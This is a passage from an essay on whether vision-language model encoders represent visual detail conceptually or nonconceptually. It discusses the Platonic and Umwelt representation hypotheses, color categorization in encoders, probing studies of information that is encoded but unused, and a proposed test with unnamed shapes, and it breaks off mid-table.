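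The results for speech are clearer. Harwath and colleagues measured how closely Gemma's audio vectors correlate with different descriptions of the recording. The correlation peaks at layer 3 for the sound's frequencies, layer 8 for speech sounds, and layer 9 for the identity and meaning of individual words. The correlation with the meaning of the whole sentence grows from layer 10 on. These peaks all fall within the 12 layers that hardly respond to the surrounding text. Fodor noted a parallel in humans, who can't help hearing a sentence of a familiar language as a sentence. They recognize its words automatically, but only because they have learned them.

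Müller finds Fodor's basic categories hard to reconcile with an innate module. *Dog* is presumably not an innate concept, and it isn't clear how an encapsulated system could have built it without help from the rest of the mind. And if *dog* can be an output, Müller sees no clear reason why "my king is in check" couldn't be one too. A network avoids the first difficulty because training on millions of captions has set the parameters of its early layers, even if the current caption doesn't affect them. In people, too, the effect of words at the moment of looking can be separated from the lasting effects of learning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study of Russian speakers, who have separate words for two kinds of blue. The speakers tell two blues apart faster when the blues have different names than when they share one. They lose this advantage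 while doing a verbal task, which suggests that the words were helping at the moment of looking.

Müller and Raftopoulos's proposal that insulation is sufficient for nonconceptual content therefore looks doubtful for models, since an insulated stage can deliver learned words and categories. Block offers a good reply in defense of nonconceptual content. He thinks that people perceive faces and causation, as well as colors and shapes, without concepts, so a layer that groups dogs together might also be sorting them perceptually. To show that the grouping is more than perceptual, researchers would have to run the inference test, for instance by replacing the dog component at layer 10 with one for cats.

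## Whether training with language shapes visual features

The language in an encoder's training data can shape its visual features even when the current prompt does not. CLIP never receives the user's question, for example, but its training rewarded it for separating images whose captions differ. To measure this effect, researchers compare caption-trained encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP with image-only ones such as DINOv2. If only the caption-trained encoders separate bicycles from motorcycles, the separation probably comes from language, but if DINOv2 also separates them, language isn't necessary for it.

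### Animals described through a single matrix

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of this kind. It connected three image encoders to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, by training one matrix on captioned images while keeping the encoders and GPT-J frozen. Of the encoders, BEIT had learned to fill in hidden parts of images without any labels, NF-ResNet had learned to sort photographs into classes that correspond to English nouns, and CLIP had learned from full captions.

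GPT-J then captioned about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animals. It named the right animal 59 percent of the time with CLIP, 43 percent with NF-ResNet, 13 percent with BEIT and 0.4 percent with an untrained encoder. Yet its mistakes were about equally reasonable with all three trained encoders. On a list of 85 properties, such as stripes and claws, the overlap between each animal and the one GPT-J most often confused it with averaged 62 percent for BEIT, 68 for NF-ResNet and 59 for CLIP. BEIT's vectors evidently conveyed that an animal was small and furry, but often not whether it was a squirrel or a rabbit.

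BEIT also usually did worse on fine distinctions when Merullo and colleagues trained linear probes directly on the encoders, which suggests that the gap was not only due to the matrix failing to pass on distinctions BEIT had made. With further training on class labels, BEIT's score on a captioning benchmark rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. This is better evidence than the comparison between encoders, which also differed in design and in how many vectors they passed to GPT-J for each image (from 2 to 196).

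A class label reaches a network as an arbitrary number, with no word attached. BEIT therefore caught up using only information about which images belong together, without anything as rich as a sentence. The people who drew up the classes took those groupings from English.

### Good labels and poor captions

DINOv2, which was trained without captions, makes this harder to interpret. Krojer and colleagues, who label image tokens with similar words from captions, found that DINOv2's tokens match fitting words about as often as those of caption-trained encoders. With LLaMA 3 as the language model, DINOv2 scored 15 points higher than SigLIP. But when GPT-4o rated the models' own captions from 1 to 10 for accuracy and detail, models with DINOv2 averaged 4.4, while those with CLIP or SigLIP averaged 6.8.

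In tests by Harwath and colleagues, DINOv2 separated breeds of cats and dogs at least as well as SigLIP 2, which was trained on captions. This suggests that DINOv2, unlike BEIT, captures more than coarse kinds. Its poor captions may therefore have more to do with the connector than with a lack of the detail that good captions need. Training had already pulled CLIP's vectors towards captions, whereas DINOv2's connector had to learn which words matched its vectors from about 96,000 examples.

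DINOv2's tokens may match words because the categories come from the visual world. Photographs of bicycles resemble one another in many ways, so an encoder that captures these resemblances will tend to group them, whether or not it was trained with language. Alternatively, the connector may supply the categories, because it learned from captions.

A result from Krojer and colleagues supports the second explanation. When they trained a connector to locate objects instead of producing captions, its tokens matched words less often and shared none of their nearest words with the tokens from caption training. The encoder was CLIP, which learned from captions, so even an encoder trained that way doesn't determine which words its tokens end up near.

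That result shows that the match with words depends on caption training, but not that caption training creates the categories. A single-matrix connector can rotate, stretch and discard directions, but it can't separate two groups of vectors that no flat boundary separated before. With CLIP, replacing the usual three-layer connector with a single matrix changed interpretability by only 0.2 points. The same test with DINOv2 would be more informative, because a three-layer connector could separate some of the categories itself.

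I find it most plausible that DINOv2 forms the groups and the connector attaches them to words, because DINOv2's vectors fell into groups that matched real categories in tests without a connector. Researchers could check this by removing every example with a bicycle from the connector's training data. If patches of bicycles still landed near "bicycle", DINOv2's groups would have to be arranged enough like the language model's words for the connector to match a category it wasn't trained on.

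### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) would predict such a shared arrangement. It proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, with images and texts as different shadows of the same world.

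To measure agreement between a vision model and a language model, they take *n* photographs with captions. For photograph *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the *k* photographs closest to it in the vision model, and let *B*ᵢ be the *k* items whose captions are closest to its caption in the language model. The score is the average overlap:

alignment = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*

If the red bicycle has ten neighbors in each model and three of them are the same, it contributes 0.3.

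Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models, including vision models trained only on images. CLIP was more similar to language models than image-only encoders were, so training on captions brings an encoder closer to language. Further training on class labels made CLIP less similar to language models. The same kind of training had made BEIT's features easier to describe in words, perhaps because class labels added nouns that BEIT lacked but weakened CLIP's representation of everything else in its captions.

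Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for convergence. They define how strongly two events go together as their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

which is positive when *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance would predict. Bicycles and helmets would have a high value. Some networks learn by telling pairs that occur together from random pairs, and with enough data and capacity, their vectors come to satisfy

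*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = PMI(*a*, *b*) + constant

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, bicycles appear with helmets as often in pictures as in text. The PMI values are then the same, and the two networks learn the same pattern of similarities.

Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. A photograph can't show that someone believes in freedom of speech, and a description of a total eclipse leaves out most of what an observer sees. Huh and colleagues accept this limit, and found that vision and language models agree more when captions are more detailed, as their argument predicts. But agreement between the two kinds of model reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

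### How much of the agreement survives

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that both width and depth can make larger models look more alike than they are. Global measures such as CKA give even unrelated vectors a score above zero. This score rises with *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in each vector, which is larger in wider models, and *n* is the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

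To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the photographs, recomputed the score each time, including the choice of the best layers, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence on global measures largely disappeared, but the overlap between nearest neighbors remained. For that overlap, the score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbors among a thousand photographs, so a score of 0.16 is well above chance.

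Even nearby distances didn't match, though. The networks place the same things close to a bicycle, but at different distances from it. By Churchland's standard, which compares two networks by correlating their distances, they are less similar than their shared neighbors suggest.

Global measures had never supported the hypothesis well. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a very weak trend with CKA. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), however, local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

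The overlap between neighbors may depend on using few photographs. In an example from Koepke et al. (2026), a car's nearest neighbor in a small collection is likely to be another car, whether a model compares photographs or captions. In a very large collection, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make of car in any pose. Both matches are closer, but the two models' neighbors now overlap less. Vision and language models therefore share mostly coarse structure, at the level of cars and bicycles.

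### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain the agreement differently. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world it can sense and that matters to it. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. A network's architecture, training data and objective similarly constrain what it represents. On this view, two systems develop similar representations where these constraints overlap, and neither is approaching a single best model of reality.

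The two hypotheses differ most in how they explain mismatches between systems' representations. If there is one best representation, departures from it should mostly be errors that shrink as models improve. Bosch and colleagues expect many differences to be systematic and to last. They point out that most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, and that better performance doesn't always make a network's representations more like those in the brain. Huh and colleagues partly allow for this by limiting their claim to systems that do well on many tasks.

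A weakness of the Umwelt hypothesis is that it can explain almost any agreement after the fact by some shared constraint. Bosch and colleagues even allow for universal representations, such as those of solid obstacles, which an animal can detect by sight, touch or echo. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to specify beforehand which constraint will produce which difference. Caption training is a good candidate for such a constraint, because captions mention some things in a picture far more than others. An encoder trained on them should keep what people mention and lose more of the rest.

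### Kinds without words

DINOv2 groups bicycles together even though its training included no text. This is a problem for a strong conceptualist about models, who would hold that visual categories come from language. Any wider convergence without language would be a bigger problem. McDowell isn't committed to the strong view, since he treats a mechanism's content as only as-if content. But if he says this about DINOv2, he can't count CLIP's sorted vectors as evidence for his own view either.

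Finding that networks share a structure does not by itself show that the world comes already sorted into kinds that any capable network will pick up. Drawing that conclusion also invites the charge of relying on the categorial Given, which Sellars rejected. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) distinguish the claim that networks share a structure from the claims that the sharing is growing, that the structure is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it captures reality at its most fundamental. They defend the first claim and reject the last.

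Dragons are one of their examples. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have nearly the same place among other words, near "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons are similarly placed among pictures. Dragons don't exist, so a shared category needn't correspond to a kind of thing in the world. They also use Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". In their version, something is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so fitting the evidence so far can't show that our categories, rather than strange ones like grue, are fundamental.

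Ramidi and Scharp trace the shared structure to human experience. People write about things together because they encounter them together, and their pictures and recordings show the same patterns. This makes DINOv2 a less pure case of learning without language than it seems. It learned without captions, but people took the photographs, and they tend to photograph things they have names for.

Huh and colleagues can predict convergence without making the error Sellars identified, because the shared structure could simply be what he called picturing. The error would be to infer that DINOv2 is aware of bicycles *as* bicycles, or that its groupings already justify calling something a bicycle.

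### Categorical perception

So far the comparison has been about which things an encoder groups. Language might also change how far apart it places them. In *categorical perception*, two things on either side of a category boundary seem more different than two equally different things on the same side. Psychologists first demonstrated this with speech sounds and later with faces and colors. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, uses a simple formula for it:

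*d*(*i*, *j*) = *g*(*i*, *j*) + λ · *c*(*i*, *j*)

Here *g* is the distance along the underlying scale, *c* is 1 if the two things belong to different categories and 0 otherwise, and λ is the amount that a category boundary adds.

Suppose three bicycles are painted in shades A, B and C, which lie on a line from red to orange. Neighboring shades are 20 units apart in CIELAB, a color space whose distances roughly match how different colors look to people. People call A and B "red" and C "orange". If λ is 15, the distance from A to B stays at 20, while that from B to C becomes 35.

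To find out whether captions cause such a boost, researchers could train one encoder without captions and an otherwise identical one with them. The distances might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | A to B, both "red" | B to C, "red" and "orange" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without captions | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Trained with captions | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The change across the boundary is 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06, and the change within "red" is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02. The difference, 0.08, is the effect of the captions. Looking only at the caption-trained encoder would overstate this effect, because B and C were already slightly further apart than the pair within "red" without captions.

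In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025) used this measure with people. Their 96 participants rated how different the two fish in each pair of drawings looked, learned by trial and error to sort the fish into two invented species, then rated the same pairs again. About 40 percent learned the categories. For them, fish of different species came to look more different and fish of the same species more alike. Those who had the same practice but didn't learn the categories showed no such change. The learners also had a stronger early brain response after learning, 80 to 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared. Pérez-Gay and colleagues take this as further evidence that learning a category can change perception itself. Defenders of encapsulated vision can reply that learning changes only what people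 attend to.

In a network, a boost at a boundary is weak evidence of a concept. Cacioli looked at how six language models represent numbers and found a boost at 10 and at 100, where numbers gain a digit, but none around the temperature where the word changes from "cold" to "hot". Three families of models showed the boost at 10 but couldn't report whether a number had one digit or two. The way numbers are written was enough to produce the boost. The way image files encode color might have similar effects, for instance where blue overtakes green as the largest of a pixel's three numbers.

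### Color in eleven encoders

*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven encoders using 330 standard color chips, shown as flat patches and as shaded spheres. The human reference was a model of color naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. The model's 86 categories overlap, so a shade can be partly red and partly orange.

When an algorithm grouped each encoder's vectors, the groups matched the human categories to a similar degree whatever the training. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the scores ran from 0.27 to 0.36, with overlapping margins of error. Caption training evidently didn't give encoders markedly more human color categories. (The study did not compare equal steps within and across a boundary, so it wasn't a direct test of categorical perception.)

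Larger differences appeared when Igali and Shamoi correlated the distances between colors in each encoder with the distances in the human model. Some of that agreement only reflects how different the colors look, which CIELAB distances already capture. They removed this part with a partial correlation,

*p* = (*r*ₑₕ − *r*ₑ𝒸 *r*ₕ𝒸) / √((1 − *r*ₑ𝒸²)(1 − *r*ₕ𝒸²))

where *e* stands for the encoder, *h* for the human model and *c* for CIELAB. The results for the shaded spheres were as follows:

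| Training | Encoders | Correlation with human model | After removing CIELAB distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding hidden parts of images | 2 MAE models | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| Images alone, by self-distillation | 2 DINOv2 models | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Class labels | 2 ViT models | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Captions | 5 CLIP and SigLIP models | 0.44 to 0.56 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

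MAE and DINOv2 both learned from images alone, yet DINOv2 scores much closer to CLIP than to MAE, so the main divide here isn't between encoders with and without language. An encoder trained to rebuild missing pixels must keep track of their color, and the other kinds of training demand this less. This pattern fits the Umwelt hypothesis better than the idea of one best representation. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, so Igali and Shamoi claim only an association.

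Models rank differently when judged by other standards. Igali and Shamoi cite Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of sixteen networks, in which CLIP came closest to people's judgments of color similarity.

Captions made a clearer difference in natural pictures. Igali and Shamoi trained probes to recover the colors of the main object and the background from each encoder's summaries of 7,744 images. With caption-trained encoders, the probes were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate for the object than for the background. The gap was 7 to 11 points for DINOv2 and the class-trained encoders, and at most 2 points for MAE. The Umwelt hypothesis should predict this sort of difference, since captions are more likely to mention the red of a bicycle than the gray of the road behind it.

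Caption training seems to favor the colors of objects over colors in general, which has some bearing on McDowell's later view that experience presents a color and a shape together as features of one object. But an encoder could also favor object colors by giving the foreground more weight, without binding color to shape, and DINOv2, which was trained without captions, shows much of the same effect.

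The layers nearest the input show little sign of language, so any effect of captions on color arises mostly later in the encoder. All eleven encoders already match the human color model in these early layers. This is expected because the first step is close to a weighted sum of pixel values, which gives similar colors similar vectors. The match then declines steadily with depth in the caption-trained encoders, and DINOv2 shows a similar decline.

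### The names that models give to colors

We can learn little about a model's encoder from the color words in its answers. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name 957 plain colors, 100 times each. All six used a shared set of 21 terms, which made up 67.7 percent of the answers. The share was over 88 percent for GLM4.1V and MiniCPM, while Qwen2.5 and JanusPro used other terms about half the time, often adding words such as "light" and "dark".

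The models did best on colors that people name consistently. On 111 typical examples of basic colors, they agreed with human names 83 to 100 percent of the time. On the full set of 330 color chips, they agreed with computer models of human color naming 64 to 83 percent of the time.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues also found that the choice of language model affects color names independently of how the system processes images. GLM4.1V calls many different blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguishes light and dark ones. This difference could come from what their encoders keep, or just as easily from which words their language models tend to use.

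## Whether models encode more than they can report

A model that calls two different blues "blue" may have lost the difference between them, or it may encode the difference and leave it out of its answer. Evans held that people see shades they have no concept for. The nearest measurable counterpart in a model is visual detail that it encodes but never uses in its answers.

Such detail does not by itself show that Evans's view fits the model, because there are at least three possible explanations when a probe decodes detail that is missing from the model's answers. The model may represent the detail without having a concept that fits it, which would be content without concepts. It may have the right concept but fail to connect the detail with its answer, which is a routing failure. Or the probe may have found a pattern that has no effect on the model's processing.

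These explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is a routing failure, changing the question or the flow of attention should let the model name the detail. If the model encodes the detail but has no concept for it, no rewording of the question should help, but the detail should still affect something the model does. If the detail is used only by the probe, removing it from the activations should not change the model's behavior.

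### Dots on a chart

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, looked for such a gap in scatter plots. They drew 768 plots, each with 1 to 16 colored shapes on an 8-by-8 grid, and asked three models about them. LLaMA-3.2 11B listed the coordinates correctly 91 percent of the time on the simplest plots but 20 percent of the time on crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision 7B reached 60 percent with two points and also fell to 20 percent. InternVL3 14B stayed near 100 percent.

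The researchers then trained linear probes at each layer to predict the coordinates of a particular object, such as the red square. They held back 16 of the 64 positions for testing. The probes were 100 percent accurate in the vision encoders of all three models. They were less accurate inside the language models. Accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered, rose gradually in LLaMA-3.2 without reaching the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3, the model that also answered best.

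When Tartaglini and colleagues wrote the correct coordinates into the models' reasoning, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on most of the basic questions. The models can therefore work with numbers, so missing concepts can't explain their errors. More likely, the position information isn't passed properly from the encoder to the language model, though the language model might still hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

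A defender of nonconceptual content can still argue that the encoder's representations are nonconceptual. In Peacocke's example, a person sees how far away a bicycle is without seeing the distance in meters, and an encoder could likewise represent a dot's position without representing it as "4, 6". The probes' success on positions absent from their training suggests that the encoder keeps horizontal and vertical position separate enough to be recombined, but maps do this too, so the result doesn't show that the encoder's representations are conceptual.

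### Wrong answers with the right color encoded

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such failures are in ordinary photographs. Using 6,074 images, they asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose an object's color from 11 options, its material from 15 or its shape from 5. The image came before the question, so the question could not affect the image tokens.

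Suppose the model says that a red traffic light is green. The probe applies the logit lens to every image token in the region of the traffic light, at every layer, and ranks the whole vocabulary. For each token it computes

*s* = (rival color words ranked below "red") / (all rival color words)

If "red" ranks above nine of ten alternatives, *s* is 0.9. Averaging *s* over the region gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression trained on human labels uses these numbers to predict whether the tokens indicate red. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Its best version measures how strongly the words "traffic light" in the question attend to the correct region. The evidence counts as encoded only if both probes succeed. Given one object that has an attribute and one that lacks it, the combined probe ranks the one that has it higher about 95 percent of the time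 for LLaVA and 91 percent for Qwen.

By this measure, the evidence was encoded in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. But the probe can be wrong in both directions, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds. Let *u* be the true share of errors in which the evidence is encoded, and *m* the share in which the probe finds nothing. To see how the probe behaves when evidence is weak, they added noise to the object, enough to degrade it but not to change the right answer. Let *m*₋ be the share in which the probe finds nothing after that. They assume that when the evidence is really missing, the probe comes up empty at least as often as it does with the noisy pictures. The errors without evidence then contribute at least (1 − *u*) × *m*₋ to *m*, and so

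*u* ≥ 1 − *m* / *m*₋

For LLaVA, *m* is 15.6 percent, and the reported lower bound of 77.5 percent implies that *m*₋ is about 69 percent. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0 percent. A similar argument gives an upper bound from pictures with everything except the object blurred, but the blurring made so little difference that this bound is not very informative.

The assumption behind the lower bound may not hold. The tokens for a fire hydrant might favor "red" because most hydrants are red, even if the model has not encoded the color of this one. Noise hides the hydrant as well as its color, so it also weakens that association. The probe would then fail to detect the color more often with noisy pictures than with pictures that really lack the evidence, and *u* could be lower than the bound. This problem is limited, because a model that relied on the same association would usually answer "red"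 correctly, and the case would not be among the errors.

An intervention supports the diagnosis more directly. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the weight of attention from the text to the object's region by about seven. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12 percent of the other errors, but it also made a little under 5 percent of the correct answers wrong. Routing failures should respond to added attention, and many of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence did, but about three quarters did not. For those, either the evidence needs more than attention to reach the answer or the probe found something the model can't use.

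This study was unlikely to detect content without concepts. The probe compares words, so it can find only what the vocabulary has a word for. The researchers also merged 61 color labels into the 11 basic ones, counting burgundy and maroon as red and teal as blue, so a model that encoded maroon and answered "red" was scored as correct. The remaining errors are ones like calling a red light green, which don't come from lacking a word, since both models can use "red".

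### An ostrich with three legs

Counting errors show that a visible detail can fail to reach a model's answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures, each with one picture edited to change a familiar number, for instance by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the unedited pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer after the edit.

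The researchers trained a small nonlinear probe at every layer of the language model to read the count from the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. When a Qwen model gave the familiar number instead of the true one, the probe still gave the true count a probability above one half at some middle layer in 49.8 percent of cases for the 3B model and 62.5 percent for the 7B model. In later layers, the probe favored the familiar number.

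They also measured whether a shift towards the true count inside the model went along with a shift in its output. In layers 12 to 23 of the 3B model the link was weak, with a slope of 0.123. From layer 24 on, the slope was 0.876. To test for causation, they used activation patching: they ran the model on the normal picture but replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the one from the edited picture. Replacing the input to layer 27 changed the output's preference for the true count by 0.067, and replacing the activation just after that layer's attention step changed it by 0.227. Replacing the final activation, which carries the whole effect of the edit, changed it by 0.301.

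Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model has the count available before it influences the answer. But the jump at layer 27's attention step suggests that most of what changes the answer arrives from other tokens at that point, so the count that the probe read earlier from the last token may have contributed little to that change. If so, only the probe used the earlier signal. The count that the model could have used was elsewhere, perhaps in the image tokens, and reached the answer late and too weakly to overcome the familiar number.

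A missing concept is again an unlikely cause, since the model can use the word "three". Training on such pairs raised accuracy on the analyzed subset from 11.6 to 65.2 percent, and swapping the language model's trained layers into the original model alone produced the full gain. One would expect this result if the language model had been failing to use the information it received.

### Blurring that changes few answers

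Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, started from the answers and blurred the part of each picture that the question was about. If *p*(*w*) is the probability of the next word *w* before blurring and *p*′(*w*) the probability after it, the model's sensitivity is

Σ *p*(*w*) log [ *p*(*w*) / *p*′(*w*) ]

summed over the vocabulary. A value of 0 means that the blur made no difference. Across six models and three benchmarks, the value was below 0.05 for between 40 and 97 percent of the questions.

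Zhang then took 83 questions to which one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, was insensitive, and trained linear probes on each model's vision encoder to tell blurred pictures from sharp ones. The probes were right 72 to 79 percent of the time, but the models' top-ranked next word changed in only 2 to 11 percent of cases. The gap of 66 to 71 points between these figures overstates the difference, because the probes would be right 50 percent of the time by chance, while the next word would never change in a model unaffected by blur.

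This study comes closest to finding information that only the probe uses. The probe learned to detect blur, but a model asked whether a dog is present need not mention blur if it can still detect the dog. The blur may also have left intact the features the model relied on. A fairer comparison would use a probe for the property the model is asked about, or ask the model which of two pictures is sharper.

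### What makes a state reportable

These studies leave open what it takes for encoded information to become available for an answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated this in Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5 and mostly with text. Their *Jacobian lens* is meant to work in earlier layers than the logit lens. It first converts an activation to the format of the last layer, with a matrix that records how small changes at that layer affect the last layer on average, over a thousand texts and all later positions:

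**J** = average of ∂**h**(last layer) / ∂**h**(this layer)

From there it works like the logit lens, turning **Jh** into scores for words. Averaging picks out what an activation disposes the model to say in general, not just in one sentence. Each word gets a direction at each layer, and the researchers treat an activation's reportable part as the part that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can rebuild.

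To get a vector for a concept, the researchers recorded the model's activation when asked to talk about that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7 percent of such a vector's variance lay in the reportable part. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport, and before it answered, they swapped the vector for the sport it had chosen with the vector for another. The new sport appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped only the reportable parts, and in 5 percent when they swapped everything else at equal strength. The smaller effect disappeared when they kept the concept from re-entering the reportable part downstream.

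The reportable part also matters for inference. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". In 90 such questions, swapping the reportable part of the unspoken idea redirected the answer 61 percent of the time. Swapping the rest redirected it 28 percent of the time, but only 6 percent when the reportable part was held fixed. So the states a model can report are largely the ones that support inference, as an inferentialist requires of concepts.

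Other states affect the output without being reportable. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text broken into lines of roughly equal width. When the model continued the text, it broke lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Replacing the forties with the sixties changed that answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. They compare this to blindsight.

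Evans's followers can cite the line-width case, because the model uses a quantity without bringing it under a number concept. But the case can't support the view that the model *lacks* the concept, since a question was enough to produce the number. At most it suggests that one quantity can exist in two formats, only one of which is conceptual. The case also differs from early vision, because in roughly the first third of the layers the lens returns mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether that reflects the model or a limit of the method. The lens therefore can't show whether early image tokens are conceptual. The large unreportable part of what the model encodes doesn't amount to a store of visual detail either, since much of it appears to consist of grammar and bookkeeping.

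Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the lens to images. For an image patch, such as part of a bicycle, they calculate how small changes to its vector in the vision encoder would affect the language model's last layer, averaged over many questions about pictures. Before reading off words, they subtract the average for ordinary photographs, because otherwise words like "photo" and "image" rank highest for nearly every picture. They find the names of objects and colors in the encoder, before the model combines the image with any text. In the language model, the question then influences which of these names become easy to read. In a model they followed through training, names became readable early, but the question reliably selected among them only later. A model thus seems to learn this routing in addition to concepts that match what is in the picture, so routing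 failures are unsurprising.

They also found that a single word often captures too little of the model's state. For a picture of the Canadian flag, "maple" ranked only 116th in the lens, yet its direction was among the five that contributed most to reconstructing that state. A shade without its own name could similarly be represented by a combination of "red", "dark" and "wine".

### A test with shapes that have no names

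Nearly all the details in these studies have names. Counts, coordinates, colors and materials are things that the models can put into words on other occasions, so when one of them fails to reach an answer, a routing failure is the natural explanation. To give content without concepts a fair chance, researchers need details that the model can't put into words at all. Shades such as red₂₇ and red₂₉ are one option. Outlines are another, and a formula can supply as many as needed. For example, they could draw blobs whose edge, in the direction θ, lies at a distance from the center of

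*r*(θ) = 1 + *a* cos 2θ + *b* cos 3θ

Small changes in *a* and *b* give a family of blobs that nobody has named.

Researchers would first check that no word or combination of words in the model's vocabulary expresses the difference between two blobs. They could have the model describe each blob a hundred times, varying the wording of the question, then give the descriptions to a fresh copy of the model and ask which blob each one describes. If the copy does no better than chance, the descriptions don't convey the difference.

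Next they would train a probe to tell the blobs apart at the connector's output, using new sizes, positions and backgrounds and a control task. They would also give the model a matching test and a naming test. In the matching test, they would show it two blobs and ask whether they have the same shape. In the naming test, they would teach it that one blob is a "dax" and that daxes are magnetic, and later ask which of two new blobs is magnetic, which requires both recognition and a simple inference. Finally, they would remove the difference between the blobs from the image tokens and repeat both tests.

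The naming task needs a precaution that Kelly's test of recognition in people does not. A person has to remember the first shape. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a language model can retrieve its earlier activations, so it could do the task just by matching the new blobs to the original picture. Researchers can prevent this by blocking attention to the first picture once the model has read the sentences about daxes. Any information about the shape that the model still has must then have been encoded with the word.

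| Matching | Naming | Effect of removing the difference | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails however the question is put | Fails | None | Only the probe exploits the difference |
| Fails, but succeeds with more attention to the blobs | Succeeds with the same help | Both jobs fail again | Routing failure |
| Succeeds | Fails | Matching fails | Content without concepts |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Both jobs fail | The model can form a concept of "that shape" |

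The probe succeeds in every row. If the model fails the naming task, researchers should repeat the task with squares and triangles, blocking attention in the same way. If the model fails with those too, its trouble is with the task, not the blobs.

Success at both jobs would not settle the dispute between McDowell and Evans, since their followers could disagree about "dax" just as they do about "that shade". A more decisive result would be if a model matched the blobs reliably but couldn't attach a name to either one or draw an inference from its shape. That would be good evidence for a counterpart of the state view, because the model would be using a visual detail without having a working concept of it or being able to acquire one readily.

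## What can be read of a model's world model

A shade or an outline is only one detail of a scene. Someone who relies on a robot usually wants to know something more connected, for example whether the robot represents a cup as standing at the edge of a table and likely to fall if somebody bumps the table. Researchers use the term *world model* for internal states that could support such expectations. A network has a world model in this sense if its internal states meet three conditions:

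- They correspond to states of the world.
- They change as the world changes.
- The network uses them to predict or to act.

Let *s* be the state of the world and *T*(*s*, *a*) the state that follows an event *a*, such as a bump. Let **h** be the network's internal state, **h**′ its internal state after it has processed the same event, and *r* a reading, meaning a rule that assigns a state of the world to each internal state. Correspondence requires that *r*(**h**) = *s* in many different situations. To change as the world changes, the internal states must also satisfy

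*r*(**h**′) = *T*(*r*(**h**), *a*)

Someone who reads the cup's position and works out what the bump will do to it should get the same answer as someone who lets the network process the bump and then reads the position. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) similarly describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, meaning one that preserves structure in this way. Sellars's robot would meet all three conditions, since its tape pictures its surroundings, changes as they change and guides its movements.

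No single method tests all of this:

| | Probe | Intervention | Behavioral test |
|---|---|---|---|
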